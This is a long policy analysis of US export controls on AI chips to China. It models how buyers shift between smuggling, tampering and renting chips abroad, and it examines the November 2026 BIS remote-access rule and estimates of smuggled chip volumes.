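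The first reason supports better enforcement as much as it counts against controls. The second is more serious because it involves algorithms, which customs officers cannot seize.

Efficiency, like any other route, can be priced per chip saved. Suppose a team of engineers costs $20 million and makes 10,000 chips do the work of 12,000, saving 2,000 chips at $10,000 each. A chip normally costs $30,000, so any developer would hire that team with or without export controls. The controls only encourage efficiency work that costs more than $30,000 per chip saved, and c₀ is the amount above $30,000. DeepSeek might have wanted its efficiency savings even if it could have bought more chips, so those savings don't show that efficiency is a cheap replacement for the chips it couldn't buy.

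American developers can use better algorithms too. If an American company has 1 million chips, a Chinese one has 100,000, and both learn to do twice as much with each chip, the American company still has ten times as much effective computing power. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that China could match American models on benchmarks while still trailing far behind in total computing power that the United States could use to spread AI through its economy. This also weakens Chatham House's third reason, because serving AI to hundreds of millions of people takes many chips, even if each model is small.

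The sceptics have a stronger case if the United States wants to deny China a particular dangerous capability altogether than if it wants to stay ahead. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take 50,000 after one doubling of efficiency and 25,000 after two. At some point a buyer could get enough chips through almost any route, despite the controls.

Efficiency also makes each smuggled chip more valuable. Suppose a chip normally costs $30,000 and earns its owner $45,000 over its life, so a buyer would pay up to $15,000 above the normal price. If better algorithms let the chip do twice as much work, and the price of that work falls by a quarter, the chip earns $67,500 and the buyer would pay up to $37,500 extra. A smuggling charge between $15,000 and $37,500 would no longer deter the buyer, so the government has to raise the floor to get the same effect.

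Chatham House would also limit the computing power used for training, restrict who can run powerful models, and check the identity of cloud customers. It argues that getting around all three controls at once would be much harder. That is true for a buyer subject to all three, but a Chinese company training its own model on Huawei chips in China wouldn't be subject to any of them.

### How many chips China can make

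Chinese chips are good enough to substitute for Western ones. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for at least a few years, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, but says they can train on Chinese chips at extra cost. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines the Chinese company Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips.

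The problem is quantity. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is one of China's largest AI data centres. They used satellite images to count and measure the cooling units on each building, and from these worked out how much power the computers inside could use. They then used estimates of Huawei's sales to judge which chips filled the buildings, and arrived at about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

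A 910C has about 76 percent of the computing power of an Nvidia H100, so the site is equivalent to about 81,000 H100s. That is about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. The estimate is rough, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, but the top of that range is still about an eighth of Colossus 2.

One site may not represent a whole country, and Cottier and Bye found two others in China that probably match or slightly exceed it. Their sales figures are a better guide. Huawei had sold about 907,000 910C chips by the end of March 2026, equivalent to about 690,000 H100s. Together, those chips would have about three-fifths of the computing power of Colossus 2.

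The shortage probably won't end soon. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei produces about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. One bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory, it would match Nvidia's total but still produce only a ninth as much computing power.

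Scarcity also changes how the cap works. Suppose Chinese chips cost $4,000 more than American ones for the same computing power, but there are too few to go round, and smuggling American chips adds $10,000. Companies that miss out on Chinese chips have to smuggle, so they would rather offer Huawei a premium of up to $10,000. Bidding therefore pushes the premium up to the cost of smuggling, instead of the Chinese chips capping companies' extra cost at $4,000. If the Chinese government holds the premium at $4,000 and decides who gets the chips, favoured companies avoid the higher cost, but everyone else still faces it.

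Hardening and enforcement can therefore still raise costs for large buyers. A laboratory that needs 500 chips may well find enough Chinese ones, but a company that wants several hundred thousand would have to take a large share of Huawei's output from other buyers.

### What controls cost in trust and sales

American companies can lose customers even when export controls work. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Lawfare reports that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips. Mills (2026) reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that the two companies were lobbying the administration in September to drop or soften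 the export provisions in the defence bill.

The H200 policy was a fair test of Sacks's argument, and the result so far is discouraging. The United States offered the chips, and the Chinese government kept most of them out. American export controls did not cause the resulting loss of sales. At $30,000 each, the chips waiting in Hong Kong would be worth $18 billion, over seven times what Nvidia sold to China in its last reported quarter. Tang and Tran had already concluded in February that the policy did not seem to be changing China's plans to replace American technology.

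Tracking could put off buyers in other countries. Tang and Tran warn that more monitoring raises a country's worries about espionage and gives it a reason to rely on its own computing power. If American companies sold 1 million chips a year abroad at $30,000 each and location checks cut those sales by 1 percent, the companies would lose $300 million a year, far more than the tracking software would cost. While chips are scarce, though, other customers would probably buy most of the unsold chips.

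Chatham House is more concerned about unpredictability, citing the reversals over the AI Diffusion Rule and the H200. Allies such as the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan have had to plan around each change, and some governments are investing in their own AI systems to depend less on American ones. This argues more strongly against constant revision than against tracking itself. A location check that stayed the same for five years might damage trust less than another reversal would.

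For now, customers who dislike American conditions have few alternatives. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it can't meet demand in China. The damage from lost trust may not appear until Huawei has chips to spare. Foreign orders could then help it expand and make Chinese chips cheaper for the buyers that the controls are meant to stop.

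## Do evaders switch to one route or use several at once?

Hardening had no benefit in the three-route example because renting was cheaper than tampering. This assumes that foreign data centres can meet all demand from restricted buyers and that every buyer can rent. If the cheapest route fills up, or some buyers can't use it, evaders will use several routes at once. Blocking one of the more expensive routes can then reduce evasion.

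### When each route has a limit

Suppose each of the same three routes can supply only a limited number of chips a year, and buyers will pay up to $12,000 per chip above the normal price. The figures are again invented.

| Route | Added cost per chip | Chips available per year |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access | $5,000 | 100,000 |
| Tampering | $8,000 | 60,000 |
| Smuggling | $10,000 | 40,000 |

If buyers want 200,000 chips or more, they use all three routes. If a government then hardens chips until tampering costs more than $12,000, buyers lose 60,000 chips because the other two routes are already full. If remote access had no limit, everyone would already be renting, and buyers would lose no chips from the same hardening.

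With limits, buyers get whatever the affordable routes can supply together, up to the number they want:

chips obtained = min{D, K₁ + K₂ + … + Kₙ}

D is the number of chips buyers want, and Kᵢ is the number route i can supply, counting only routes that cost no more than buyers will pay.

This strengthens the case for hardening, but only if hardening raises the cost of tampering enough. When chips are this scarce, buyers bid the price on every route up to $12,000, and the middlemen keep whatever exceeds their costs. Raising the cost of tampering from $8,000 to $11,000 would therefore reduce the middlemen's profit but leave all 60,000 chips in the supply.

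The result also depends on how much spare capacity the other routes have. Displacement is the share of blocked evasion that moves to another route instead of ending. The table shows what happens if the government blocks tampering completely.

| Chips buyers want | Supplied by tampering before the block | Move to smuggling | Evasion that ends | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
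| 120,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0 | 100% |
| 150,000 | 50,000 | 40,000 | 10,000 | 80% |
| 180,000 | 60,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 33% |
| 200,000 or more | 60,000 | 0 | 60,000 | 0% |

Capacity limits also change how hardening and enforcement interact. When buyers want 150,000 chips, blocking tampering alone reduces evasion by 10,000 chips and blocking remote access alone reduces it by 50,000, but blocking both reduces it by 110,000, so the two measures are strong complements. When buyers want 200,000 or more, every route is full, and blocking tampering reduces evasion by 60,000 chips whatever the government does about remote access. Neither measure then affects the value of the other. The case for waiting until enforcement improves before hardening chips is therefore weakest when every route is full.

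### How displacement changes the choice

If a measure blocks B chips and evaders replace a share d of them through other routes, it ends B × (1 − d) chips' worth of evasion. Suppose a government can spend the same money on hardening, which would block 60,000 chips, or on checking cloud customers, which would block 40,000. If a quarter of the blocked cloud use moves to another route, the checks end 30,000 chips' worth of evasion. Hardening would end the same amount if half of the blocked tampering moved elsewhere, so the government should choose hardening only if it expects less than half to move.

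Some forms of evasion may be less harmful than others, a difference that can't be measured by counting chips. If a buyer stops smuggling chips and rents the same amount of computing power instead, displacement is 100 percent, but the government has still gained something because the data centre's owner can cut the buyer off.

### Evaders who can't use the same routes

Several routes can stay in use even if none has a limit, because evaders differ. The table compares three invented buyers, with costs in thousands of dollars per chip. Tampering again has a one-off cost of $50 million, which makes it so expensive per chip for the small trader.

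| Evader | Remote access | Tampering | Smuggling | Cheapest route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company that wants 10,000 chips | 5 | 8 | 10 | Remote access |
| Military laboratory that wants 10,000 chips for secret work | Unsuitable | 8 | 10 | Tampering |
| Small trader who wants 500 chips to resell | Unsuitable | 103 | 10 | Smuggling |

The laboratory won't send secret work to a foreign data centre, and the trader needs chips to sell. Hardening would raise the laboratory's floor from $8,000 to $10,000 and leave the other two floors unchanged. Whether that is worth paying for depends on the purpose of the controls. If the main aim is to keep advanced chips away from the Chinese military, the laboratory may matter more than a company that wants ten times as many chips. If the aim is to limit China's total computing power, the laboratory matters much less.

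Ansari points out that if one cloud provider refuses a customer, the customer can split the work among several providers or countries. This is easy for many small jobs but harder for training one large model, which usually needs thousands of closely connected chips. Remote access may therefore be almost unlimited for a university but fairly tightly limited for a frontier developer.

### Metal detectors and hijackings

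Some of the best-known measurements of displacement come from research on terrorism. Airports in the United States and elsewhere installed metal detectors in January 1973. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) covers quarterly counts of several kinds of international terrorist attack from 1968 to 1988. Enders and Sandler tested whether these counts shifted after a new policy such as this one, using a statistical model in which each count could depend on recent counts of the others.

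They found that the detectors reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings, other hostage-taking and assassinations. Fortifying embassies reduced hostage sieges in the long run but increased assassinations. Enders found that other complex attacks, such as kidnappings, replaced hijackings one for one, according to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*.

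CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime-prevention programmes, describes a review that pooled five studies of airport security. On average, tighter security led to 6.25 fewer hijackings per period and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds. At face value, that is 109 percent displacement. The combined effect was not statistically significant, so the review doesn't establish whether total attacks rose, fell or stayed the same. Four of the five studies used data from the same two decades, so they probably counted many of the same attacks.

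Even if all attackers switch methods, the total harm can rise or fall. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023), in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*, note that kidnappings caused more casualties than hijackings in the 1970s, so airport metal detectors may have increased the harm by pushing attackers towards kidnapping. They also describe a wave of hijackings between 1978 and 1981, after attackers found ways around the detectors. Chip designers should expect evaders to find ways around hardening too, and a government that paid for hardening once and then stopped would probably see the benefit shrink.

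But terrorism is a poor guide to how much chip evasion would shift to other routes. A group that gives up hijacking can switch completely to kidnapping, because one kidnapping doesn't use up the opportunity for another, whereas a company that needs 100,000 chips can't switch unless another route can supply that many. The metal detectors are closer to the case of unlimited alternatives, where both models predict full displacement.

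### Drug smuggling

Drug smugglers, like chip buyers, have to move large quantities. Crawford, Reuter and colleagues (1988), in *Simulation of Adaptive Response*, built a computer model for the Pentagon of cocaine smuggling into the United States. Smugglers could choose among five air routes, five sea routes and one land route, which was safe but expensive. They judged the risk on each route from past shipments, giving recent ones more weight, and tended to choose the routes that seemed cheapest. At first they lost about a fifth of shipments by air or sea. The researchers then raised the losses to half on some of those routes:

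| Routes with heavier policing | Rise in smugglers' costs | Fall in US cocaine consumption |
|---|---|---|
| One, always the same | 1.3% | Under 1% |
| Two, always the same | 2.3% | 1% |
| Two, chosen at random | 12% | 5% |
| Five, chosen at random | 38% | 15% |
| All ten air and sea routes | 70% | 25% |

In the simulation, policing one fixed route achieved almost nothing, as the cheapest-route argument would predict for any route but the cheapest. Policing two routes had about five times the effect on costs when smugglers couldn't tell which two. Chip hardening is like a fixed patrol, because every buyer can learn which chips are protected and choose another route. Inspectors can turn up anywhere, especially if location reports help them decide where to go. The results therefore favour mobile enforcement over chip hardening.

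Seizures were a misleading measure of success. When five random routes were policed more heavily, the amount of cocaine seized rose by almost 80 percent, about five times as much as consumption fell. If BIS doubled its chip seizures, Chinese buyers might still receive nearly as many chips as before.

The simulation can't show whether smugglers use several routes, because the researchers built that behavior into the model. They set the cost of moving a quantity q along a route at aq + bqʳ, with r greater than 1, so each extra shipment costs more than the last. They explained that otherwise all the drugs would end up on one route, which is not what happens. Many of the other inputs were informed guesses.

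Gradually rising costs are probably more realistic for chips than a fixed limit. Suppose the added cost is $5,000 for the first rented chip and $8,000 for the first tampered one, and rises on each route by $1,000 for every 20,000 chips. Buyers who want 100,000 chips in total will rent 80,000 and tamper with 20,000, when the added cost reaches $9,000 on both routes. Hardening that adds $2,000 to the cost of tampering makes them rent all 100,000, which raises the added cost of the last chip by $1,000, to $10,000. Further hardening has no effect. The benefit is greater than the zero in the cheapest-route model but much less than the 60,000 chips in the model with fixed limits.

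In a later paper on the simulation, Caulkins, Crawford and Reuter (1993) concluded that more interdiction would substantially reduce US cocaine consumption only in "truly exceptional circumstances". One reason was that smugglers could always fall back on the expensive land route. In the 1988 runs, the land route's share of the cocaine that got through rose from 8 percent to 28 percent when policing increased everywhere else. Chinese-made chips might be a similar fallback under chip controls, but Huawei can't yet make enough of them.

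Cocaine traffickers seem to have spread out over time. ASU News' *Research shows cocaine trafficking adapts to law enforcement efforts* (2019) reports that the area they used grew from about 2 million square miles in 1996 to 7 million in 2017, and attributes the growth to interdiction. If they had only switched from one route to another, the area would not necessarily have grown.

### Sanctions on Iran and Russia

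Trade sanctions are closer to export controls, and estimates of displacement under them range from under 10 percent to over 100 percent. Haidar (2017), in *Sanctions and export deflection*, analyzed 1.81 million Iranian customs transactions from 2006 to 2011. After the United States, the European Union (EU), Canada and Australia restricted Iran's non-oil exports in March 2008, Iranian firms redirected two-thirds of the value of their lost trade to countries that had not imposed sanctions.

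Large Iranian exporters redirected more than small ones, and a firm was more likely to redirect goods to a country where it already had customers. This supports the idea that some evaders can switch routes more easily than others. A Chinese company with an existing business in Malaysia, for example, can probably switch more cheaply than one starting from nothing. But the Iranian firms were selling ordinary goods to willing buyers, and most could switch legally. Buyers of restricted chips would have to find someone willing to break the law, so their displacement rate may well be lower.

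After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments restricted a wide range of exports to Russia. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2024), in *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions*, looked for goods being rerouted to Russia through Armenia, Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic, which share a customs union with Russia. They made three comparisons at once: before and after the sanctions, restricted and unrestricted goods, and these three countries and the rest of the world. This helps separate evasion from ordinary growth, because rising demand in Kazakhstan, for example, should raise imports of unrestricted goods too.

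New routes appeared within two to four months. About half of the unusual trade never reached the country named on the export papers and seems to have disappeared while crossing Russia. Even so, the extra exports to the three countries replaced less than 10 percent of the fall in direct EU and British exports of restricted goods. The replacement rate varied widely by product. It was above 50 percent for more than 450 product types and well over 100 percent for portable computers. An AI chip is small and valuable, so it probably resembles a laptop more than the average product.

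Brookings' *Transshipments from the EU to Russia* (2024) gives a much higher figure, estimating that detours made up for at least half of the fall in direct Western exports. It measures something broader, because it adds Georgia and counts the rise in exports from almost every country, including China and Turkey. Brookings described its evidence as circumstantial. The lower figure is the better measure of rerouted European goods, but it leaves out Russian buyers who turned to Chinese suppliers instead.

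Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025) included those suppliers in *Working Around Sanctions. What Cost to Russia?*, which compared Russia's imports in 2021 and 2023. They found that countries that had not imposed sanctions had fully replaced the lost supply for 37 percent of restricted products. The figure for unrestricted products was 33 percent, so much of that switching may have had little to do with the restrictions. For the products most important to Russia's weapons, it was 73 percent, but Russia needed more of these products because it was at war, so part of the increase in imports met new demand rather than replacing lost supply.

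Those same products also became 122 percent more expensive. The sanctions mostly failed to reduce the volume of strategic products entering Russia, but they did rather well by the measure in the floor formula because of this price increase.

The figures for chips alone conflict. The Moscow Times (2024) cites a US Commerce Department estimate that Russia's access to semiconductors had fallen by nearly 70 percent, but it also cites a Reuters review of customs records, which found that the declared value of chip imports had "risen sharply". Higher prices can't explain all of the gap. If Russia bought 70 percent fewer chips at 122 percent higher prices, it would still spend a third less. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that Russia's imports of transistors and microprocessors fell steeply in 2022 and then returned to pre-war levels, so some of the gap may also come from when each estimate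 was made.

Much of the trade with Russia went through a few places. Hong Kong's exports of integrated circuits to Russia doubled to about $400 million in 2022, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023). Russia could replace lost supplies partly because it was buying ordinary chips that many traders stock, whereas only a few companies make advanced AI chips, and most are already short of them. Displacement should therefore be lower for AI chips than it was for Russia's strategic imports, at least while the shortage lasts.

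Chupilkin and colleagues also found that governments could reduce displacement after it had begun. In February 2023 the EU restricted the transit through Russia of goods with both civilian and military uses, and disappearances of those goods then fell relative to disappearances of other goods. Rerouting was less common for products whose sellers usually rely on bank guarantees, probably because banks have to check their customers. Cloud companies could similarly reduce evasion through rented chips by checking their own customers.

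### What has happened to chips since 2022

Several routes seem to be in use for AI chips. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit networks, used Chinese government records, South-East Asian trade data and company records to identify three ways that restricted Nvidia chips probably reach users in China. In one, universities and research institutions buy the chips directly.

This counts against the strictest cheapest-route model, in which identical buyers would all use the same route. It doesn't show whether the routes are full or the buyers differ. If the routes are full, a buyer who loses one has no other route to use, but if the buyers differ, each can move to its second choice. Prices could help distinguish these cases, because the price on a full route should be close to the most that buyers will pay, while the price on a route with spare capacity should be close to cost.

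There is less evidence that smugglers have moved between countries. *5G CATS* (2026), a paper on tracking chips, summarises two sets of allegations. In the Los Angeles case, the shipments allegedly went through Singapore and Malaysia from October 2022 to July 2025. In the other, prosecutors allege that the owner of a California server company sent more than $300 million of servers to China through the same two countries. If both accounts are right, smugglers kept using the same places for years, which makes sense because exports to them needed no licence. Smugglers may also have used other countries where investigators haven't looked. In *AI Chip Smuggling*, Kozlowskyj (2026) predicts that networks will move to new countries and perhaps ship components instead of finished machines.

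Changes of ownership are easier to connect to particular rules. For example, Megaspeed's new Singaporean owner took over within weeks of the 2023 rule on Chinese-headquartered buyers. Datenna, which sells data on Chinese businesses, reports in *Hunter-Gatherer* (2026) that BIS closed a loophole in late May 2026 that had let Chinese companies buy advanced chips through foreign subsidiaries. Some of those companies may have started renting chips instead, which was still lawful until November.

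None of the studies discussed here measures how many buyers have moved from buying chips to renting them. The Financial Times found that $1 billion in Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after the United States tightened its controls in 2025, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. Without a matching figure for the three months before, it is impossible to say how much of that was displacement. Longer-term estimates are too rough to help. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled to China through 2025, so a shift of 100,000 from smuggling to renting wouldn't be detectable.

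Growing demand makes the problem harder. Suppose Chinese buyers smuggled 50,000 chips and rented 50,000 in the year before a crackdown on smuggling, and smuggled 40,000 and rented 120,000 in the year after. Rentals have gone up by 70,000, but the displacement depends on how fast both routes would have grown without the crackdown:

| Growth without the crackdown | Chips on each route without it | Smuggling blocked | Moved to renting | Displacement |
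|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 100% |
| 100% | 100,000 | 60,000 | 20,000 | 33% |
| 140% | 120,000 | 80,000 | 0 | 0% |

These four numbers are consistent with a crackdown that had no effect and with one that ended evasion amounting to 80,000 chips. Demand for AI computing power has grown so fast that any of these growth rates is plausible.

The November 2026 rule on rented chips could provide better evidence, because it has a clear date and affects only some customers. Analysts could use the Russian study's method to compare rentals by Chinese-owned companies with rentals by, for example, Indian ones, before and after the rule. Ansari notes that cloud companies already record the necessary data for billing, including the type of chip and the hours used. If chip buyers adapt as fast as Russia's suppliers did, the first signs of displacement should appear by March 2027.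 The main difficulty would be front companies, which would hide some of the Chinese customers.

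## Which route is cheapest now, including rented compute abroad

For years, a Chinese company could rent American chips in a foreign data centre without a licence. It needed no front company and ran little risk of prosecution, so it may have paid no more than other customers. Smuggled chips sold well above the normal price. Until BIS changed the rules on 19 November 2026, renting was therefore probably the cheapest route for any buyer who could find enough chips to rent.

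Renting compute abroad needed no licence because BIS's definition of an export did not cover it. A customer in Shanghai can run a program on chips in Malaysia without any chip crossing a border. BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its rules, and it repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

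By contrast, sellers have needed a licence since November 2023 to supply advanced chips to a foreign subsidiary of any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips go. According to Mondaq, BIS confirmed in June 2026 guidance that this requirement was still fully in force, even though it had stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. Datenna was probably referring to this guidance when it described a loophole being closed, although the guidance only restated an existing rule.

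Before November, the seller needed a licence to sell 5,000 chips to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary, but a Malaysian company could buy the same chips for the same building and rent them all to that subsidiary without anyone needing a licence.

### What a chip could reveal about its user

Location checks and physical hardening don't affect renting compute abroad, so a chip could make renting harder only by reporting what it is doing or who is using it.

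To report its workload, the chip could count its calculations and its traffic with other chips, then sign the totals. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, constantly exchanging data, while answering users' questions takes much smaller groups. An inspector could use the totals to recognise a large training run without seeing the model. But an American company and a Chinese one that trained similar models would produce similar totals, so the inspector still wouldn't know who the customer was.

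A report identifying a chip's user would depend on the data centre operator, who would check each customer's identity and issue a digital credential. The chip would not run a job without one. A regulator could then add up how many chips each customer was using across many sites. The chip can check that a credential is genuine but cannot determine who owns the company that holds it, so somebody would still have to search company registers for a Chinese parent.

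Both reports would also need an organisation to receive them and rules to protect customers' commercial secrets. Some cloud customers pay for encryption that hides their work from the operator, so engineers would have to design workload reports that preserve that protection.

An honest cloud company's billing records already contain most of what its chips could report about their users. Signed reports from the chips help only when the operator might lie, and a dishonest operator has both physical access to the chips and a reason to tamper with them. If governments ever rely on chips to report their users, tamper resistance will start to matter for remote access too.

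### The November 2026 rule

For now, the United States relies on licences. BIS issued the new rule as an interim final rule, so it applies immediately, but the public can comment until 19 January 2027. BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

The main control applies to data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China (including Hong Kong), Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. It also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in one of these places. A supplier needs a licence to export advanced chips to such a data centre, or to pass them on abroad, if it knows the data centre will use them this way. In export law, being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it, so a supplier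 can't protect itself by not asking. BIS expects exporters and data centres to look into their customers' direct and indirect owners.

The threshold is 12 million TPP in total, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS will decide applications for rentals above it case by case, so the cost of this route now depends heavily on how many it approves.

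The rule also applies after chips are delivered. If a data centre in Japan buys chips for Japanese customers and later rents more than the threshold to a Chinese company, it needs a licence for the change of use, even if it took no part in the original export. Installing the chips in foreign-made servers doesn't remove this requirement, because the usual exemption for products with a small share of American content doesn't apply.

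Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". Certain shipments already in transit may be completed by 21 December, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Stopping by the deadline may not resolve the legal status of earlier rentals, because the rule also makes claims about it that Morrison Foerster considers contestable.

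Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what shoppers or social-media users see next, are exempt. This could be a large gap, because the same chips can also train language models, and inspectors can't tell which use is happening from the chips' location or the customer's name. A signed workload report might help, since the exemption depends on what the chips are doing.

Under the second main control, suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an American ultimate parent, are exempt if the supplier files reports, which Stan says are monthly. The exemption covers only this country licence, so an American cloud company can bring chips into Malaysia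 without one but still needs a data-centre licence if it serves Chinese customers above the threshold.

The rule also affects the alternatives to renting. Chip factories must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips unless they can show otherwise, and they have fewer ways to show this when the designer is in a country that faces a licence requirement. This should make it harder for Chinese designers to have their chips made abroad. BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions or stricter export rules.

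Companies reacted before BIS had punished anyone. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, cites reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to halt AI-server shipments to the four South-East Asian countries on the list. Banks have reportedly put loans for related projects on hold, and data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. These sales need watching because a new owner outside BIS's view could be a source of smuggled chips.

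### How many chips fit under the threshold

TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The law firm Perkins Coie equates 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, which gives the same figure. The threshold is therefore:

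12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

With Nvidia's newer B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000, it is only about 330 chips.

This is stricter than the licence exception in the AI Diffusion Rule, which had a yearly limit of 26.9 million TPP, according to the law firm Kelley Drye (2025). The new threshold is less than half of that and doesn't grow from year to year.

Running 760 H100s for a year provides as much computation as running 100,000 for less than three days. That is enough for a university to do a great deal, but too little for a frontier developer to train its largest model.

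The threshold applies to a single data centre or to a group of sites linked by a network so that they share work and data as if they were one. Ten separate sites could each provide 700 H100s to Chinese customers without passing the threshold. If the operator linked them, they would count as 7,000 chips and need a licence.

This is a sensible way to restrict training, because the chips that train a large model usually need fast connections to one another. It restricts inference (running a finished model to answer users' questions) much less, because each site can hold its own copy of the model and work independently. A company that wanted 100,000 H100s for inference could in principle spread them over about 132 sites, although finding that many willing providers would be difficult. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to move training into China and keep inference abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

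It is less clear whose use counts towards the total. BIS's introduction to the rule refers in one place to computing power for "companies" headquartered in the listed countries and in another to power for "an entity" there. If the threshold applies to each customer separately, a data centre could rent 700 H100s to each of ten Chinese companies without a licence, but if it applies to their combined use, the second customer would take the data centre over the threshold. BIS could settle this in its response to comments.

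In early November, Nvidia reportedly set its own limit, telling foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue from customers outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). If all customers pay the same rent, up to 49 percent of a provider's chips could still serve Chinese companies. For a provider with 20,000 H100s in one place, that is 9,800 chips, about 13 times the BIS threshold. Nvidia's limit is stricter than the BIS threshold only for providers with fewer than about 1,550 H100s.

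### Data centres in the United States

The biggest gap may be in the United States itself. The rule covers data centres "wherever located", but like the older controls it applies only when a chip leaves the country or changes hands abroad. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

The November rule is close to the one-sided policy that Tan expected to push Chinese companies towards American data centres. A Chinese developer that loses access to chips in Malaysia can try to rent the same chips in Virginia, where the law doesn't raise the rental price.

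American investigators could at least visit these data centres without asking another country's permission. But the Chinese company would still get the computing power unless Congress passed a law such as Lawler's bill on remote access.

It is uncertain how much American capacity Chinese companies could get. They would compete with American developers for scarce chips and electricity, and a new data centre can take years to build. Some landlords and banks would refuse a Chinese tenant whose access Congress might end at any time.

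### What smuggled chips cost

Black-market prices show how much buyers will pay to have a chip inside China. In July 2025, a Financial Times investigation reported by Engadget found servers with eight B200 chips on sale in China for up to about $489,000, roughly 50 percent above American prices. That implies an American price of about $326,000, so smuggling added about $20,000 per chip.

By November 2026 the price had risen steeply, but accounts differ on what the new figure measures. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) gives $2.8 million as the black-market price of a "rack" of B300s, Nvidia's more recent Blackwell chip. Udinmwen calls the same $2.8 million a markup. The number of chips in a rack matters even more. Traders in the 2025 investigation used "rack" to mean an eight-chip server, but a full-sized rack might hold four such servers, and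 Nvidia's largest racks hold 72 chips.

The table shows how much each reading would add to the normal price per chip. The assumed normal price is $50,000 for a chip in a server, based on the average import price of about $400,000 per server that Nanos and colleagues report for servers from Malaysia and Indonesia.

| Chips in a rack | If $2.8 million is the full price | If $2.8 million is the markup |
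|---|---|---|
| 8 | $300,000 | $350,000 |
| 32 | $37,500 | $87,500 |
| 72 | Less than the normal price | $39,000 |

We can rule out one reading because a surging black-market price can't be lower than the normal one. The reading in the top row is possible but extreme. At an assumed $3 an hour, renting a chip for three years of constant use costs about $79,000, so nobody who could rent on those terms would pay $350,000 for a smuggled one. The buyers would have to be people who can't rent at all, perhaps because their work is secret.

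Even the lowest plausible figure, $37,500 per chip, is nearly twice the July 2025 premium and far above the $10,000 smuggling cost in the earlier invented example.

These are prices, and the smugglers' own costs may be much lower while chips are scarce. The reports of higher prices came in the same week as the reports of Nvidia's 51 percent rule and before BIS acted. The increase is consistent with buyers switching from renting to smuggling, but growing demand for AI could also have caused it.

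### How many chips reach China

Estimates of smuggling vary widely, partly because they cover different periods and count different things.

| Source | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS (2025) | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, with a middle estimate of 140,000 |
| Estimate cited by Tavenner | 2024 and 2025 | More than 450,000 chips |
| Epoch AI (2026) | Up to the end of 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents |
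| Nanos and colleagues (December 2026) | All years so far | Chips that use more than 1.5 gigawatts |
| Nanos and colleagues (December 2026) | 2026 | At least about $11 billion worth |

An H100 uses about 1.3 kilowatts, counting its share of the server, and a B200 about 1.8. So 1.5 gigawatts would power roughly 1.2 million H100s or 830,000 B200s, before allowing for cooling. The B200s would have as much computing power as 1.9 million H100s. These totals are near or above the top of Epoch AI's range, but they include most of another year of smuggling.

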